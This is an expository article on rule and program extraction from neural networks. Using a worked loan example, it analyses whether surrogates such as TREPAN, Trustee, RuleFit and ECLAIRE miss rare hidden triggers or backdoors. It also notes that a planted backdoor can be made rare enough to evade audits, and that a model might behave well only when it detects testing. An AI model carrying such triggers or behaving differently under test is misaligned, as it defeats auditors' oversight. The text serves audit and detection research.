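# Extracting rules and programs from trained neural networks: do the extracts keep rare behavior and hidden triggers?

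## What is extracted from a network, and what does fidelity measure?

A neural network is a computer model that learns a task from examples. It stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers, from which a person can tell very little about how the network will behave. Rule extraction is the attempt to restate a trained network in a form people can follow, such as a decision tree, a list of if-then rules, or a short program. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and dated the first method to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s. Interest then fell, but has returned as networks have moved into medicine, finance and other fields where somebody must answer for a decision.

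A *surrogate* is a readable tree, rule list or program built to reproduce a trained network's behavior. *REALM* (2026), which presents one such method, describes surrogates as a common strategy where people need to audit or debug a network or hold someone accountable for it. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual justification, that people may interpret the surrogate in place of the original if the two are similar enough; most of the difficulty is in deciding how similar they must be.

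### A network and three ways to write it down

A trained network computes a function f that always gives the same answer f(x) for the same input x. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, defines the basic kind, the feedforward network, as a layered graph. The first layer holds the input values. Each node in a later layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function, which is typically nonlinear. For classification, the last layer holds one score per class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers in the training examples.

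Suppose a bank has trained such a network on 30 yes/no facts about each loan applicant, x1 to x30. The network approves every application in which x1 and x2 are both yes. Regardless of x1 and x2, it also approves every application in which 20 of the other 28 inputs match one particular pattern that nobody at the bank knows about.

A decision tree has a test at each branching point and an answer at each end point, or leaf. Written with one leaf per line, a tree for the loan network might be:

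```
x1 = no               ->  refuse
x1 = yes,  x2 = no    ->  refuse
x1 = yes,  x2 = yes   ->  approve
```

In a rule list the order matters, because the first condition that holds settles the answer:

```
if x1 = no:         refuse
else if x2 = no:    refuse
else:               approve
```

A program can also store intermediate results, count and loop. With 1 for yes and 0 for no:

```
def decide(x):
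    score = x[1] + x[2]
    return "approve" if score == 2 else "refuse"
```

All three compute the same surrogate g, "approve if x1 and x2", and none of them contains the pattern. For a task this small, the choice between them is a matter of preference. Programs have an advantage for networks that process sequences, because a loop can handle an input of any length. In *Weights to Code*, for instance, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) obtained short Python programs from a specially designed version of the transformer, the type of network used in today's language models.

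The loan network's hidden pattern is a *trigger*, a rare input pattern that makes a network depart from its usual behavior. If someone put the trigger-dependent behavior into the model on purpose, it is a *backdoor*. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), in which the US standards institute NIST defines terms for attacks on learning systems, gives the example of an image model whose training data an attacker has tampered with. When a picture contains a square of white pixels, the model outputs the label the attacker chose. Researchers who test detection methods insert *planted triggers* so that they know the right answer beforehand. The function f would be the same whether the loan pattern came from a fraudster or from an accident of training, so no one can tell from f alone which it was.

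### Queries or weights

One way to build a surrogate is *query-based extraction*, which uses only the network's outputs on chosen inputs. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about explanations, does this with a few lines of Python that train a network, use it to label the data, and fit a tree at most three levels deep to those labels instead of the true ones. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that almost any method for learning trees or rules from data will work if the network's outputs replace the correct answers.

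*Weight-based extraction* works from the network's parameters or from its internal activations, the values that the nodes take while the network runs. DeepRED, an older method that *Bern2Edge* (2026) describes, extracts intermediate rules layer by layer and uses decision trees to describe what the hidden layers do. The literature calls query-based methods *pedagogical*, weight-based methods *decompositional*, and mixtures of the two *eclectic*. The terms go back to a 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. According to *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), weight-based methods typically scale only to very small networks, because the number of combinations to search grows exponentially with the number of input attributes.

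The difference matters a good deal for hidden triggers. A query-based method can detect a trigger only if one of its queries contains the pattern. A weight-based method has an advantage because the weights must encode the pattern's effect even if no test input shows it. In practice this advantage can shrink, because a complete translation of the weights tends to be far too long to read and has to be shortened. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate small transformers into programs, then shorten the programs with a procedure that weighs brevity against agreement with the original. They count a program as faithful if agreement is at least 90%. A weight-based method can therefore lose a trigger during shortening if the inputs used to measure agreement do not contain it.

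### Fidelity

*Fidelity* is the probability that surrogate and network give the same answer on an input x drawn from a stated distribution D:

Fid_D(g, f) = P( g(x) = f(x) ), with x drawn from D.

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) distinguishes this probability from the share of a given set of examples on which the two models agree. Experiments usually report this share, which estimates the probability only for the distribution that the examples came from. Huang and colleagues use "match accuracy" for a strict version in which the program must match the network's prediction at every scored position of a sequence. When the outputs are numbers instead of classes, researchers measure the average squared difference between the two models' outputs, or R², the share of the variation in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces.

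For the loan network the calculation is short. If every input is yes or no with equal chance, the 20-input pattern turns up with probability 2^-20, about one in a million. Even then the surrogate gives a wrong answer only if x1 and x2 are not both yes, which has probability 3/4. So g and f disagree with probability (3/4)·2^-20, about 7 in 10 million. Counted out, that is 768 applications among the 1,073,741,824 possible ones. Other choices of D give very different figures for the same two models (in each case x1, x2 and the remaining inputs are uniform unless the row says otherwise):

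| Distribution D | Fidelity of "approve if x1 and x2" |
|---|---|
| All 30 inputs uniform | 99.99993% |
| One application in a hundred carries the pattern | 99.25% |
| Every application carries the pattern | 25% |
| Every application carries the pattern, and x1 and x2 are not both yes | 0% |

A fidelity figure therefore means little without the distribution it was measured on. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines fidelity as agreement "under a specified evaluation distribution" and writes the overall error as an average of the errors in separate regions, weighted by each region's probability. Large errors in a low-probability region can thus leave the average almost unchanged. Burger trained a small network on a two-dimensional task, picked 50 points where the network was nearly undecided, and fitted a simple logistic model around each. The mean squared difference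 between the two models' probabilities was 0.0536 over the whole sampled neighborhood. It was about twice as large, 0.1094, within 0.3 of the chosen point, where the logistic model was supposed to explain the network. Only about 4% of the sampled points fall that close.

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found a similar drop outside the training data. Eshbaugh trained a network on California housing data from the middle 80% of the income range, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate reproduced about 65% of the variation in the network's output within that range, and 29% among the lowest-income tenth of homes.

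Fidelity is also distorted when one answer is common. A surrogate that refuses every loan agrees with the loan network on 75% of uniform inputs, and one that never flags a payment scores 99.9% against a network that flags one in a thousand. Burger corrects for this with a skill score that compares the surrogate with a constant guess, where 1 means exact agreement and 0 means no better than the constant. In the experiment above, the surrogates scored 0.742 overall and only 0.258 near the chosen points. Others compute fidelity separately for each class, which the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists as a practice for unbalanced data. These corrections are sensible, but they would not expose the loan trigger, because it adds only a few approvals to a class that is already large. Among the applications that the network approves, the surrogate still disagrees on only about 3 in a million.

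Fidelity is also different from accuracy, which compares answers with the truth. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, reported both for TREPAN, their query-based method. On heart-disease data, the extracted tree was right in 81.8% of test cases and agreed with the network in 94.1%. On a task of recognizing promoters, stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene starts, the tree was right more often (87.6%) than it agreed with the network (85.7%). The network was right in 90.6% of cases. Since the task has two classes, these figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong in nearly 6% of cases. In Eshbaugh's insurance example, fidelity was much higher than accuracy. A linear surrogate matched a network's predictions of medical costs with an R² of 0.92, but reached only 0.67 against the true costs. The network itself reached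 0.87 against the true costs, and a linear model fitted directly to the data reached 0.78.

A surrogate's accuracy should not reassure an auditor. If most applicants with the hidden pattern default, the three-leaf tree makes better loan decisions than the network because it leaves out the network's fault, which a surrogate with full fidelity would reproduce.

### The fidelity gap

The *fidelity gap* is the quantity that matters for rare behavior. It is fidelity on ordinary inputs minus fidelity on the rare inputs that an audit is meant to find. The loan surrogate has 100% fidelity on applications without the pattern and 25% on those with it, so its gap is 75 percentage points, even though its overall fidelity is 99.99993%. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) used the same term for differences in fidelity between groups of people. The arithmetic is much the same here, with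 a rare kind of input in place of a group.

Fidelity can differ greatly between groups of inputs even in networks where nobody has hidden anything. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) explains an image classifier one class at a time. It first trains an intermediate model that sees only a map of recurring image parts, then turns that model into a scorecard. Each part earns points if it covers enough of the picture, and the picture belongs to the class if the total is high enough. On the three main classes, the intermediate model averaged about 99% fidelity, balanced between pictures the classifier accepts and pictures it rejects. Most of the rejected pictures were easy, and the intermediate model also rejected 99.8% of the ordinary pictures that the classifier rejects. Agreement fell to 92.7% on other dog breeds when the class was "beagle", and to 87.4% on other road vehicles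 when it was "school bus". Across twenty randomly chosen target classes, agreement averaged 65.3% on pictures from the five classes that the classifier places closest to the target.

The readable scorecard did somewhat worse than the intermediate model on these near neighbors, averaging 62.3%. The beagle scorecard had a balanced fidelity of 98.6%, but it rejected only 15.7% of the near-neighbor pictures that the classifier rejects, because the parts it counts also occur on other hounds.

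Tredowicz and colleagues could measure this gap because they knew which inputs to test. Bassets and foxhounds are obvious test cases for a beagle detector, and pictures of them are easy to find. When a trigger is unknown, nobody has a sample of the rare inputs, so nobody can compute the second term of the subtraction. I also would not read the AtomEx figures as an estimate of how well surrogates perform on triggers.

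 Their errors cluster where the classifier is close to changing its mind, whereas a trigger can sit far from any such borderline.

### Explaining a network or replacing it

People build surrogates to replace a network or to explain it, and a trigger missing from the surrogate has opposite consequences in the two cases. *Bern2Edge*, for example, extracts a compact set of rules to replace the network on small devices. If the bank replaces its network with the three-leaf tree, the 768 odd approvals disappear, so replacement can even serve as a defense. More often, the network stays in service and the surrogate explains it. The trigger then still works, and the bank's files describe a rule that the network does not always follow.

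Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues against this explanatory use. A completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary, so any explanation that differs from the model must be wrong on some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the network. The percentage argument is weak against the loan surrogate, which is wrong 7 times in 10 million, and the problem in that case is which applications it gets wrong.

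Rudin also objects that a surrogate, whatever its fidelity, may match the network's outputs while using completely different features. Mairhöfer and colleagues give the same warning about decision structure. If every past applicant had the same answer for x2 and x3, then "approve if x1 and x3" would score exactly as well on the bank's records as "approve if x1 and x2". High fidelity supports claims about the network's answers on D, but claims about its reasons need further evidence.

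An *audit* is an examination of a model to find behavior its users would not accept. The three-leaf tree describes the loan network's answers almost perfectly but gives an auditor no hint of the one behavior worth reporting. The question for every extraction method is whether its extract keeps the behavior an auditor most needs to see.

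## How are trees and rules learned from a network, and where do rare cases drop out?

A method can lose a trigger even when its queries include it, because it has to condense thousands of answers into a handful of rules. Suppose someone extracting a tree from the loan network samples 10,000 applications with x1 = no, and five of them carry the hidden pattern, though a random sample of that size would usually contain none. The network approves those five and refuses the other 9,995. A surrogate that refuses everyone with x1 = no is wrong about 0.05% of these applications. Whether the finished surrogate does any better depends on how the method splits, stops, prunes and ranks.

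### TREPAN

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1995, treats extraction as an ordinary problem of learning a tree from examples. The network first labels its own training examples, and TREPAN takes these labels as correct.

Ordinary tree learners choose their lowest splits from very few examples, because every split divides the data further. TREPAN makes up the shortage by generating synthetic inputs and querying the network about each one. At each node, it adds enough of them to reach a minimum number of examples, which was 1,000 in the 1995 experiments. A synthetic application at the node "x1 = no" must have x1 = no, and TREPAN draws the other values at random.

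TREPAN draws these values to imitate the training data. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, explains that drawing them uniformly would suit someone who wanted equally high fidelity everywhere, but a short tree that achieves this may not exist, so the method should concentrate on the places where real examples are most likely to fall. TREPAN also draws each feature's value separately, so a synthetic example can contain one value without another that always accompanies it in the data. To limit this, TREPAN re-estimates the distributions at a node if a statistical test finds that the examples there differ from those higher in the tree.

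To split a node, TREPAN looks for the test with the highest information gain, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the network's answer. It then tries to extend this into an m-of-n test, such as "at least 2 of these 3 conditions hold", by adding one condition at a time. Each addition must raise the gain and cause a statistically significant change in which inputs go down which branch. Craven added the second requirement to prevent overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its sample.

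Most tree learners finish one branch before they start the next. TREPAN always expands the node with the highest score:

score(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N))

Reach(N) is the share of inputs that arrive at node N, and fidelity(N) is the share of those on which the tree and network agree, so the score is the share of all inputs that reach N and on which the two disagree. Half of all applications have x1 = no, so the node with the five triggered cases scores 0.5 × 0.0005 = 0.00025. A node that only 2% of applications reach, but where the tree disagrees with the network one time in ten, scores 0.002 and is split first. Trees in the 1995 experiments had at most 15 internal nodes (nodes that hold a test), so a node with a score as low as 0.00025 may never be split.

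TREPAN can also close a node permanently. It turns the node into a leaf if all the sampled answers there are the same and there are at least z²(1 − ε)/ε of them, where ε is the tolerated share of other answers and z depends on the confidence required. With the 1995 settings (ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence), this takes 52 answers. The trigger in the example is a hundred times rarer than the 5% tolerance. A single triggered case in the sample makes the answers differ and keeps the node open, but the node still has to wait in the queue.

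In recognizing protein-coding stretches of DNA, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 internal nodes and agreed with the network on 92.4% of test cases. C4.5, a standard learner that Craven and Shavlik trained directly on the data, produced trees that had 155 internal nodes and were slightly less accurate. TREPAN's tree is clearly the better summary of the network's usual behavior, but it disagrees with the network on the other 7.6% of cases, and readers can't tell from the tree which cases those are.

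### Greedy splitting

Tree learners are usually greedy, meaning that at each node they choose the test that helps most right away and do not revisit the choice. They often measure how much a test helps by the drop in Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the classes in a node are. For two classes, Li, Li and colleagues write Gini impurity as 2p(1 − p) in *Interpreting Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Security via Rule Extraction*, where p is the share of one class. The gain from a split is the node's impurity minus the average impurity of the two parts, weighted by their sizes.

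In the node with 10,000 applications, p is 5/10,000. Suppose the tree tests one of the 20 inputs in the hidden pattern. About half of the applications have the right value, including all five triggered ones:

```
before the split:   2 × 0.0005 × 0.9995          = 0.0009995
after the split:    ½ × (2 × 0.001 × 0.999) + ½ × 0 = 0.0009990
gain:                                              0.0000005
```

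The gain is 5 in 10 million, and it has to compete with the gains that irrelevant tests achieve by accident.

| Test applied to the 10,000 applications | Gain, per 10 million |
|---|---|
| One part of the trigger | 5 |
| An irrelevant yes/no input that happens to put all five on one side (1 chance in 16) | 5 |
| An irrelevant numeric cutoff that separates 100 applications, one of them triggered | 18 |
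| An irrelevant yes/no input, if the network also approves 200 of these applications for ordinary reasons (average) | about 40 |

With only a few yes/no inputs and no other approvals in the node, the tree would often split on the trigger. But if the form also records ten amounts that are unrelated to the pattern and to one another, each has about a 43% chance of offering a better cutoff, and the chance that at least one does is more than 99%. The last row is closer to most real data, where nodes are seldom pure. There, an input that is part of the trigger would average about 44 and an irrelevant one 40, but the chance variation between inputs is much larger than that difference.

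Even if every split is correct, fidelity does not improve during the first ten. Each leaf predicts the majority answer of the cases in it. The five triggered cases are among 5,000 after one correct split and among 2,500 after two, so every leaf still predicts "refuse". After the eleventh split, about ten cases are left in the group, half of them triggered, and the prediction can change. The new branch tests only 11 of the pattern's 20 conditions, so it predicts approval for 512 times as many applications as carry the pattern.

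Craven notes that a split may achieve nothing by itself but still be worth making because of the splits that follow. The standard learners CART and C4.5 therefore grow an oversized tree first and prune it afterwards. TREPAN instead stops early, partly because the problem did not seem to arise in Craven's experiments. Craven suggests that m-of-n tests may explain why. These tests could also help with a trigger, since one test can hold the whole pattern ("20 of these 20"), but the search still has to begin with the best single condition, where the trigger's advantage is smallest. Losing a rare trigger would also hardly change the score in experiments that measure average fidelity.

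When growth ends, TREPAN merges neighboring leaves that give the same answer, which simplifies the tree without changing its predictions. Merging also deletes an unfinished trigger branch, whose first ten splits all lead to "refuse", and this removes the only hint that that part of the tree was worth splitting.

The finished tree assigns an answer to every possible input, so it has no visible gap where the trigger should be. Craven counts this as an advantage over rule sets, which can leave some inputs uncovered. For an auditor, though, an uncovered input could be a useful warning. Li and colleagues use uncovered inputs this way in their method for anomaly detectors, which are models that learn what normal data look like and flag everything else. Their rules describe only normal inputs, and they treat any input that matches no rule as anomalous. This would catch a trigger that takes an input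 outside the normal range. But the loan pattern uses ordinary answers to ordinary questions, so a broad rule for normal applications would probably cover it.

### Trustee

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, present Trustee, a tree extractor for people who run computer networks and want to know whether they can rely on a model that detects attacks. They object to capping a tree's size while it grows, as TREPAN does, because the cap can keep out important rules. Trustee grows large trees first and cuts them down later. With the starting values that Jacobs and colleagues recommend, it works like this:

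```
label the data with the model's answers
repeat 10 times:                               # outer loop
    repeat 50 times:                           # inner loop
        draw 30% of the data at random
        divide the draw into a training part and a test part
        fit a tree to the training part
        find the test cases where tree and model disagree
        add those cases to the data, with the model's answers
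    take the tree with the highest fidelity
    keep only its 10 largest branches          # top-k pruning, k = 10
return the tree that agrees best with the others
```

The inner loop borrows from imitation learning, in which a student copies an expert and the expert corrects the student's mistakes. Here the student is the tree, which Trustee fits with CART, and the expert is the model. The correction step helps rare cases. If a tree refuses a triggered application that the model approves, the loop adds a second copy of that application to the data, and it can add another whenever a later tree misses it. The copies increase the trigger's share of the data, so separating the triggered applications improves a later tree's fit more. But the copies add no information about which inputs matter, so a tree can isolate five much-copied applications by some accidental feature they share and still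 miss the trigger pattern.

Top-k pruning then works in the opposite direction. It ranks the branches by *support*, the share of inputs each covers, and keeps only the first k. A branch that covers five applications in 10,000 will be at or near the bottom of that ranking, however accurate it is. Trustee extracted a tree of 899 nodes, with 450 branches, from one traffic classifier, and Jacobs and colleagues set k = 3 to get a readable tree.

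They write that the tail of the ranking can "for all practical purposes, be ignored" when the goal is to explain the model's most important decisions, because in many cases the tail consists of "specific decisions of the black-box model that are overfitted" to its training data.

This reason confuses two kinds of overfitting. CART is prone to overfitting, as Jacobs and colleagues note, and some small branches exist only because the tree has fitted accidents of its sample. Removing those improves the explanation. But the quoted sentence is about the *model's* decisions. A network that has overfitted its training data behaves oddly on certain inputs and will keep doing so in service. A backdoor that an attacker plants through a few tampered training examples is a specific decision of this kind, which the network has learned from a small part of its data. Support cannot distinguish a branch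 that reproduces such a decision from one that fits an accident of the tree's sample, because both cover few cases.

Each tree comes from different random draws, so any one of them might be misleading. Trustee's outer loop therefore returns the tree with the highest average agreement with the others. It compares the trees after pruning, when most rare branches are gone. If one tree in ten still had a branch for the trigger, it would disagree with the other nine on the triggered cases. These cases are so few that they would rarely change which tree is chosen, but they would lower the average agreement of the tree that gets them right.

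### RuleFit

Instead of producing one tree, RuleFit collects short rules from many trees and keeps the most useful ones (Friedman and Popescu, 2008, *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*). They designed it to learn from data, but like other such methods, it can learn from a network's outputs instead. RuleSHAP, a later extraction method, builds on RuleFit.

RuleFit begins with boosting, which fits a sequence of small trees, each correcting some of the error that the earlier ones left. Every node below the top of a tree yields a rule that consists of all the conditions on the path to that node. A tree with six leaves gives ten rules, so the 500 such trees in one of Friedman and Popescu's experiments gave 5,000. The rules then enter a weighted sum,

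F(x) = a₀ + a₁r₁(x) + … + a_K r_K(x),

where rₖ(x) is 1 if rule k applies to input x and 0 if it does not. (The full method also includes the original inputs as terms.) RuleFit chooses the coefficients by lasso regression, which minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty typically sets 80% to 90% of the coefficients to exactly zero, and those rules drop out.

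A long trigger may be lost before the regression starts. A rule with 20 conditions can come only from a tree with at least 21 leaves. RuleFit varies the size of its trees at random, but if they average six leaves, fewer than one in a hundred will have 21 or more. Shorter rules can still contain part of the trigger.

Suppose a rule does pick out the five triggered applications, with approval scored as 1 and refusal as −1. If the other rules predict refusal for all five, the error is 2 on each, or 10 in total. Another rule covers 5,000 applications and would correct an error of 0.1 on each, or 500 in total. With squared error and the rest of the model held fixed, a rule gets a nonzero coefficient only if twice its total exceeds λ. Any λ between 20 and 1,000 therefore removes the trigger's rule and keeps the common one, even though the trigger's rule corrects an error 20 times as large wherever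 it applies. RuleFit picks the λ that predicts best on held-out data, and five cases in 10,000 have little influence on that choice.

Friedman and Popescu deliberately penalize rules with very small or very large support more heavily, because such rules depend on only a few training examples and make the model less stable. They do this by leaving the rules unscaled, whereas the common practice is to rescale all the terms so that the penalty treats them equally.

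RuleFit ranks the surviving rules by importance,

Iₖ = |aₖ| · √(sₖ(1 − sₖ)),

where sₖ is the rule's support. The square root is 0.5 for a rule that covers half of the data and 0.022 for one that covers five cases in 10,000. If both rules have the same coefficient, the common one scores 22 times as high. At the trigger's natural rate of about one in a million, it would score 512 times as high. Someone who reads only the top ten or twenty rules will not get as far as the trigger.

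The same paper also defines a local importance, |aₖ| · |rₖ(x) − sₖ|, which measures how much a rule matters for one input x. This measure reverses the ranking. For a triggered application, the rare rule scores almost the full |aₖ|, while a rule that covers half of the data scores half of its own |aₖ|. RuleFit can therefore bring a rare rule to the top if the rule survived the regression and the reader already has a triggered input.

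### Rules from hidden activations

Splits on the inputs are weak because no single part of a trigger is very informative. A hidden node in the network may already combine the parts. If one node responded only to the complete loan pattern, a test on that node would separate the five approvals in a single split. The gain would be 0.0009995, about 2,000 times the gain from testing one part of the pattern.

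In *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) present ECLAIRE, a method that uses this. For each hidden layer, it learns rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activations. It then learns a second set of rules that predict, from the original inputs, when the conditions of each rule in the first set hold. ECLAIRE goes straight from each hidden layer to the inputs, whereas DeepRED translates one layer at a time. This direct approach keeps ECLAIRE's running time manageable for deep networks.

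They tested the idea on a task that is hard for greedy learners. Each of 1,000 points had ten coordinates between 0 and 1, and the right answer was "yes" if exactly one of the first two coordinates rounded to 1. Neither coordinate is useful without the other. For a query-based comparison, they fitted a tree learner called C5.0 to the network's answers. It found no rules, gave the same answer every time, and agreed with the network in 53% of cases. ECLAIRE agreed with it in 91.4% of cases, with 87 rules on average. Nothing in this task was rare, so the experiment isolates the weakness of greedy splitting and shows that using hidden activations can avoid this weakness.

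In its second step, ECLAIRE fits a tree to the same sample to express "this hidden node is active" in terms of the inputs. If a rare trigger activates the node in only five of 10,000 cases, the greedy splitting problem recurs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found a similar problem on a task with 26 classes, one for each letter of the alphabet. ECLAIRE's fidelity was 55.7%, below the 60.3% of the query-based method. Their explanation is that with many classes, few samples satisfy the conditions of any one rule, and decision trees are known to handle such unbalanced problems badly.

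A minimum node size can also make the extracted rules miss rare cases. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues control the size of their rule sets by forbidding C5.0 to split a node with fewer than μ samples. For two older methods on a particle-physics task, they had to set μ at 2.5% to 3% of the data for the methods to finish within six hours. In a sample of 10,000, 2.5% is 250 cases. After six correct splits, the five triggered applications would be in a node of about 160, which is too small to split again, and the leaf would predict "refuse". ECLAIRE could run with μ at 0.08% on the same task, which would be eight cases in 10,000, just low enough for the eleven splits that the loan trigger needs.

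Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, go further and state the rules themselves in terms of hidden nodes. They apply this to ResNet, a large image classifier for which rules about single pixels would be meaningless. One of their rules identifies a dog by visual parts such as nose, legs and ears. For each class, the method finds the nodes that are specific to that class and active for at least a set share of its inputs, 95% in their example. It then selects the nodes in the previous layer that contribute most to these on average, sets a threshold for each, and records which combinations of values above and below these thresholds occur.

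This selection makes the method's output easier to read, but it favors nodes that matter for typical members of a class. A node that responds only to the loan trigger is inactive for nearly all approved applications, so it fails the 95% test, and its average contribution is close to zero. The final step records every combination that occurs, even if it occurs only once, but these combinations include only the selected nodes. If the trigger works through other nodes, a triggered application will appear as a slightly odd combination of ordinary features or won't look unusual at all.

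### Short by design

The designers of these methods would not consider leaving out rare branches a defect. Craven wanted trees that people can understand, and assumed from the start that a complete description of a network would often be too complicated. Jacobs and colleagues want to give network operators a few branches that they can compare with what they know about internet traffic. They claim that a tree proves a model untrustworthy if it exposes a fault, but that finding no fault does not prove the model trustworthy. A short tree used in this way can be very valuable, and is not misleading just because it misses a trigger.

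The argument from overfitting is less convincing. It comes from ordinary learning, where data are noisy and five odd cases may be mistakes. A network always gives the same answer to the same input, so its answers contain no such noise. If it approves five applications that the tree would refuse, those approvals are part of the network's behavior.

It is still uncertain which inputs caused the five approvals, but a few more queries can settle that. For the loan network, it is enough to change each of the 30 inputs of one of these applications in turn and see which changes turn the approval into a refusal. Exactly 20 do, and these are the inputs in the pattern. TREPAN already queries the network for extra answers at every node, so an extraction method could in principle check its small branches this way before discarding them.

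A Trustee user can set a larger k and run the method again to see more branches. But each run draws new random samples, and Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that a second run will typically prune a different tree. That tree may lack a branch that the first run found and cut.

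## How many queries does it take to meet a rare trigger?

The previous section assumed that the sample contained five triggered applications. The chance that random queries include even one is easy to calculate.

### Random queries

Let p be the probability that surrogate and network disagree on an input drawn from D, which is one minus the fidelity. A single query misses the disagreement with probability 1 − p, and n independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. To push this chance of failure down to δ, n must satisfy

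(1 − p)^n ≤ δ, which gives n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ ln(1/δ) / p.

The approximation holds because −ln(1 − p) is almost exactly p when p is small. For 95% confidence δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the rule of thumb is 3/p queries. For the loan network and the surrogate "approve if x1 and x2", p is (3/4)·2^-20, or about 7 in 10 million:

| Random queries | Chance of at least one disagreement |
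|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 7% |
| 1 million | 51% |
| 4.2 million | 95% |
| 6.4 million | 99% |

If a query takes a millisecond, 4.2 million of them take 70 minutes, so anyone who thinks to run that many could find this trigger. At a second per query, they take 48 days. Each further condition doubles the number of queries. On a longer form, a trigger with 40 conditions would need about 4.4 trillion queries, which would take about 140 years at a millisecond each.

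By the same formula, if n random queries produce no disagreement, an auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n. After 100,000 such queries, that limit is 3 in 100,000, which is 42 times the loan trigger's actual rate, so the test can't rule out the trigger.

These figures assume that each answer on the form is equally likely to be yes or no, and p is very sensitive to that assumption. If 80% of applicants give each of the 20 answers in the pattern, independently, then more than 1% of applications carry the pattern, and about 350 queries are enough for 95% confidence. If only 20% give each answer, the number rises to about 380 trillion. Someone who plants a backdoor can make the trigger this rare by choosing unusual answers.

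### What a PAC guarantee covers

Some extraction methods come with a mathematical guarantee of fidelity, usually a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee. This means that with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of queries ("probably"), the surrogate disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D ("approximately").

The reasoning extends the calculation above. A surrogate that disagrees with the network more often than ε has a chance of less than (1 − ε)^n, and so less than e^(−εn), of agreeing on all n queries. An extraction method chooses among many candidate surrogates, however, and any bad one might pass by luck. If there are |H| candidates, the chance that some bad one passes is at most |H|·e^(−εn), and this is no more than δ when

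n ≥ (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ).

The result holds for any D, even an unknown one, as long as the queries come from D. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* extends it to trees that get up to k of the sampled answers wrong, but this requires a larger sample. Its experiments use language models that fill in "he" or "she" in sentences such as "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer". With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the theorem required between 124 and 546 queries, depending on k and the size of the tree.

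The template combines 5 birth periods, 9 places and 8 occupations into 360 sentences, of which 45 (12.5%) are about nurses. If all sentences are equally likely, an ε of 0.2 is large enough that a tree could give the wrong pronoun for every nurse. The extracted trees did not make this error ("nurse → female" was their most frequent rule), but the guarantee would not have excluded it. Asking the model about all 360 sentences would have taken fewer queries than the largest sample and avoided sampling error.

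Any trigger rarer than ε also fits within the allowance. Excluding the loan trigger would require an ε below 7 in 10 million, and the formula then requires about 280,000 times as many queries as at ε = 0.2. A sample that large would contain triggered applications, so no short tree could match every answer in it. The method would have to return a longer tree or give up, and an auditor could learn something from either result.

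*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) applies a similar guarantee to surrogates for networks that classify sequences. Its surrogates are small state machines that read a sequence item by item and can store a few values for comparison. The method draws 600 fresh sequences from D and accepts a surrogate that disagrees with the network on at most 30 of them, which guarantees, with 95% confidence, agreement of at least 90%. Then, around each sampled sequence on which the two models agree, it searches for a small change that alters the surrogate's answer. It accepts the surrogate only if no such change also alters the network's answer or exposes a disagreement. As the report notes, the network may still change its answer somewhere nearby where the surrogate does not. The search can therefore miss a trigger that the surrogate lacks, because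 it considers only changes that alter the surrogate's answer.

### Triggers that never occur in D

The argument so far assumes that p is greater than zero. Suppose that two of the 20 conditions in the loan pattern are "has never had a loan" and "has repaid an earlier loan". No honest applicant answers yes to both. If D is the stream of honest applications, then p = 0, and the chance of missing the trigger is (1 − 0)^n = 1 for every n. The surrogate's fidelity on D is exactly 100%, and a PAC guarantee holds for any ε. A fraudster who knows the pattern can still fill in the form to match it.

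The same happens when D is a random draw from the bank's file of past applications, because an input that is not in the file will never turn up. More samples from D cannot help in either case, so the auditor needs a different D.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest making the distribution "wide enough" to give some probability, however small, to every input that the model could meet in use. They have in mind a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of being tested. Widening D makes an impossible search possible, though still long. For the loan form, the obvious wide distribution is uniform yes/no answers, with which the search again takes 4.2 million queries.

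A wide distribution can also make the surrogate describe ordinary cases badly. Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) show this in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, using a network that predicts credit-card defaults in Taiwan from 23 facts about each client. They assumed that privacy rules made the training data unavailable, so they queried the network on 10,000 artificial clients with randomly generated values and fitted a tree to the answers. The tree agreed with the network on 82.7% of the artificial clients but only 25.3% of real ones.

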